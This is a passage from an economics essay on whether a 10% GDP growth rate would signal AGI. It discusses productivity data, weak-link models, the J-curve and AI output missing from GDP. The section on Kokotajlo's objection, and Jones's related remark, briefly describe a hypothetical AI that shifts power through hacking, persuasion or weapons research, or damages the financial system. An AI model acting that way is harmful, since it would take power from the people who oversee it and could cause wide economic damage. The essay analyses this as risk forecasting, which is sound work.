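| GDP, second quarter | 2.2% |
| GDP, third quarter | 4.3% |
| GDP, third quarter, before adjusting for inflation | 6.2% |
| Output per hour worked, year to the third quarter | 2.1% |
| Output per hour, average since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| Output per hour, average from 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |

The third-quarter figure comes close to the 5% version of Nadella's test, but it is annualized, and the economy grew by 1.1% over the three months. Forecasters expect growth of 2.6% for 2026 as a whole and between 1.9% and 2.5% for 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

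Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain all of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. It also finds that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. The staff did most of their analysis in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, but a few months of a better model would hardly have changed the result.

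### How one slow task can limit output

Growth could stay low even with AGI if some necessary work remained slow. Suppose a product requires two equally important tasks, design and assembly. Let x be how much design work gets done and y how much assembly, with both starting at 1. If neither task can replace the other, output might follow this formula:

output = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

The table shows what happens if AI improves design while assembly stays at 1. The last column assumes that the income from each task is proportional to how much a small increase in that task adds to output.

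| Design (x) | Output | Design's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

In this example, unlimited design only doubles output. If the doubling took ten years, growth would average 7.2% a year and then stop. If it took 30 years, growth would average 2.3%, which would not stand out. The company that owned the AI would also earn a shrinking share of the income, because design would no longer be scarce. An AI could therefore have nearly unlimited design ability and still produce only modest growth and low revenue.

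The economist Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that, in the US industries it studies, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and the tasks that stayed with people held back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes Jones and Tonetti's projections that output will be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion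 might become detectable some time after 2100. A gain of 4% over 14 years is about 0.3 percentage points a year, a third of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's revision to its third-quarter figure within a month.

These results depend on how many tasks remain slow. If AI can do a share *a* of all tasks in unlimited quantity and output of the rest stays the same, total output rises to 1 / (1 − a) times its old level. Output doubles if AI does half of the tasks and rises tenfold if it does 90%, enough for 24 years of growth at 10% a year. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect slow growth if AI automates half the economy, but a weaker one if it can do nearly everything.

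AGI in the ordinary sense falls between these cases, because it covers most cognitive tasks but not physical work. It could help engineers build better robots, which would also raise y. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, expects faster growth for this reason. It describes the remaining obstacles in robotics as fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and predicts that the weak links after 2030 will mostly be constraints such as energy supply rather than human labor. But new power plants also take years to build, so growth could still lag well behind AGI.

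### Reorganization and electric motors

New technology can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year, then has ten of those employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Sales | $10 million | $9 million | $12 million |
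| Value of the redesign work | – | $1 million | – |
| Sales plus redesign work | $10 million | $10 million | $12 million |

Official statistics usually count the company's sales but leave out the redesign, although it is an investment just like a new machine. Measured output per employee therefore falls by 10% and then jumps by 33%, while true output per employee stays level and then rises by 20%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would have made US productivity about 16% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

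Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* (2026) quotes economist Joël Blit on why it matters to redesign a business around a new technology. Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its stock and help customers find books, while Amazon rebuilt the whole bookselling business around it. Companies that only add AI to their existing work should expect smaller gains than those that redesign their work around it.

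The economic historian Paul David made a similar argument about electricity in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, 40 years after Edison's power station.

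AGI should spread faster than electric motors did. Factory owners waited partly because their old buildings and engines still worked, and partly because they had to plan new factories themselves. AGI could do much of the planning for its own adoption, but not the hiring, licensing and negotiating that Patel and Amodei disagreed about.

The J-curve is also hard to test. A Federal Reserve note (July 2026) describes the costs of adjusting to AI as difficult to quantify and not directly observable. Someone who is sure that AGI exists could therefore blame any productivity shortfall on hidden investment. US productivity is growing, so if companies are in the dip, something else is more than offsetting it.

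### AI output missing from GDP

Statisticians may also be undercounting the growth that AI has already caused. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) calculates that US growth over the year to August was about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the official figures leave out most of the value Nvidia adds by designing chips.

GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made in Taiwan and sells it for $40,000 to a server maker abroad. The server maker then sells it to an American data center for $50,000.

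| Per chip | What should count | What does count |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's design) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The chip never crosses the US border on its way from Nvidia to the server maker, so customs officials record no export. The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks the data. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its own GDP, so no country counts it. If Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace, the error could reach almost two percentage points of US growth by the end of 2028.

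The missing $30,000 is real output, but it comes from selling hardware to companies that expect demand for AI. Counting it would show a larger AI boom without showing that AI did more work. It would also make little difference to Nadella's test, since 0.3 points of US growth adds less than 0.1 points to world growth.

Statisticians may be missing much more of what AI models themselves produce. Economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate spending on AI computing at roughly $250 billion a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026). GDP includes that spending, but each dollar buys more computing as chips improve. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a study on the Bank of Canada's website, estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year.

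How much a 21-fold increase in AI output raises GDP depends on how much people value the extra output. Suppose AI made up 0.3% of the economy before the increase. Valued at the old prices, the extra output would add six percentage points to growth (20 × 0.3%). In the weak-link formula, with a weight of 0.3% for AI instead of 50%, the same increase raises total output by only 0.3%. The formula probably understates the gain, because people find new uses for cheap AI. But six points is surely too high, because someone who wants one good summary of a court judgment gains little from having 21. GDP also excludes the consumer surplus from free chatbots, as revenue does.

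### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against waiting for economic growth to accelerate. He thinks the most important date is the point of no return, after which people can do little more to reduce the risks of AI, and that it may come before GDP growth speeds up. An AI that was exceptional at hacking, persuasion or weapons research could change who holds power while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Power has shifted without rapid growth in the past, as when Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century, while the world economy was growing by well under 1% a year.

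Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition depends partly on what the software could do, so a model could meet it before growth changed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used growth to describe the pace of change. He expected a slow version, in which world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so growth would pass Nadella's threshold well before the most extreme changes.

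Christiano's reason is that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before an extremely powerful one. The weaker AI would already be very valuable, and companies would use it widely. In a related argument from 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett said they expect most of AI's value to come from automating work throughout the economy, not from research. A researcher's job needs so many abilities that an AI able to do all of it could already do many other jobs.

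These replies hold only if companies adopt each generation of AI before the next one arrives. If a model useful to accountants comes out ten years before one that could overpower an army, the accountants' extra output will show up in GDP before the second model appears. But if the gap is 18 months, most large firms will still be reorganizing when the second model appears. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast companies change. The 2026 figures favor Kokotajlo so far, because capabilities rose quickly while AI's effect on productivity stayed small.

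In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth would speed up there first, but he thought most of his points still applied. Jones, who expects slow growth, agrees with part of the objection to using GDP. An economy depends on its weakest links, so damaging one can be very costly. An AI that excelled only at software could therefore cause great harm by hacking the financial system long before it made anyone much richer.

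### Growth without AGI

Building data centers raises GDP whether or not the AI they run is any good. Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1%* (2025) reports the economist Jason Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure overstates the boom's effect, because GDP subtracts imported equipment and some of the money and workers would otherwise have gone to other industries.

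Such investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose a $30 trillion economy raises its data center spending from $300 billion to $600 billion in one year. According to ColoradoBiz, computer gear makes up about three-quarters of a data center's cost. If all of that gear is imported, the extra spending adds $75 billion to GDP, or 0.25%. If spending stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, even if customers are using all of the data centers' capacity.

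Optimism about AI can raise growth too. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that richer households, whose shares had gained value, were driving consumer spending. If their shares rose because investors expected AGI, part of the growth came from that expectation and can't be evidence that the expectation was right. According to Angelo (2026), Nadella made a similar point at Davos in January 2026, when he said that AI growth from investment alone could be a sign of a bubble.

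Countries have also grown by more than 10% in a year for reasons unrelated to AI. China averaged about 10% a year for three decades by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil. Ireland's grew by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there, which shows that a few firms' accounts can distort even GDP. None of these would explain such growth across the whole developed world over several years. Developed countries as a group have no richer countries to copy, and moving profits among them doesn't raise their combined GDP.

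### How late the signal would come

Statistical reporting adds the shortest delay. The first estimate of US growth comes out about a month after the quarter ends, though later revisions can be large. The third-quarter figure was revised from 3.4% to 4.3%, largely because of new data on software prices. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) notes that another estimate is due on December 23.

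Telling a lasting rise in growth from ordinary ups and downs takes much longer. If a country's growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and a rise counts as detectable once average growth is two standard errors above the old average, detecting it takes (2 × 1.5 / rise)² years.

| Lasting rise in yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 100 |
| 1 point | 9 |
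| 2 points | 2 to 3 |
| 3 points or more | 1 |

Growth is more likely to rise gradually to 10% than to jump there, which would make Nadella's test harder to read. If AGI arrived when the world economy was growing by 3% a year and raised growth by one percentage point each year, growth would reach 10% in the seventh year. By the end of that year, the economy would be 60% larger than when AGI arrived and 30% larger than it would have been without AGI. People would have noticed the change in their jobs and in shops long before growth reached 10%.

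If developed economies grew 10% a year for several years, even after subtracting the construction boom, that would be strong evidence that machines were doing most of the work. It would not prove that any one system was AGI, since a few hundred specialized systems might together do the same work.

Low growth, like low revenue, is weak evidence against AGI at first. Suppose growth has a 95% chance of still being below 5% two years after AGI arrives, and a 99% chance if AGI has not arrived. Growth below 5% then has a likelihood ratio of 0.96, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. If the chance with AGI falls to 30% after 15 years and the chance without it stays at 99%, the ratio is 0.3. On these assumptions, slow growth in 2027 would hardly count against Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra, but slow growth until 2041 would be a good reason to doubt it.
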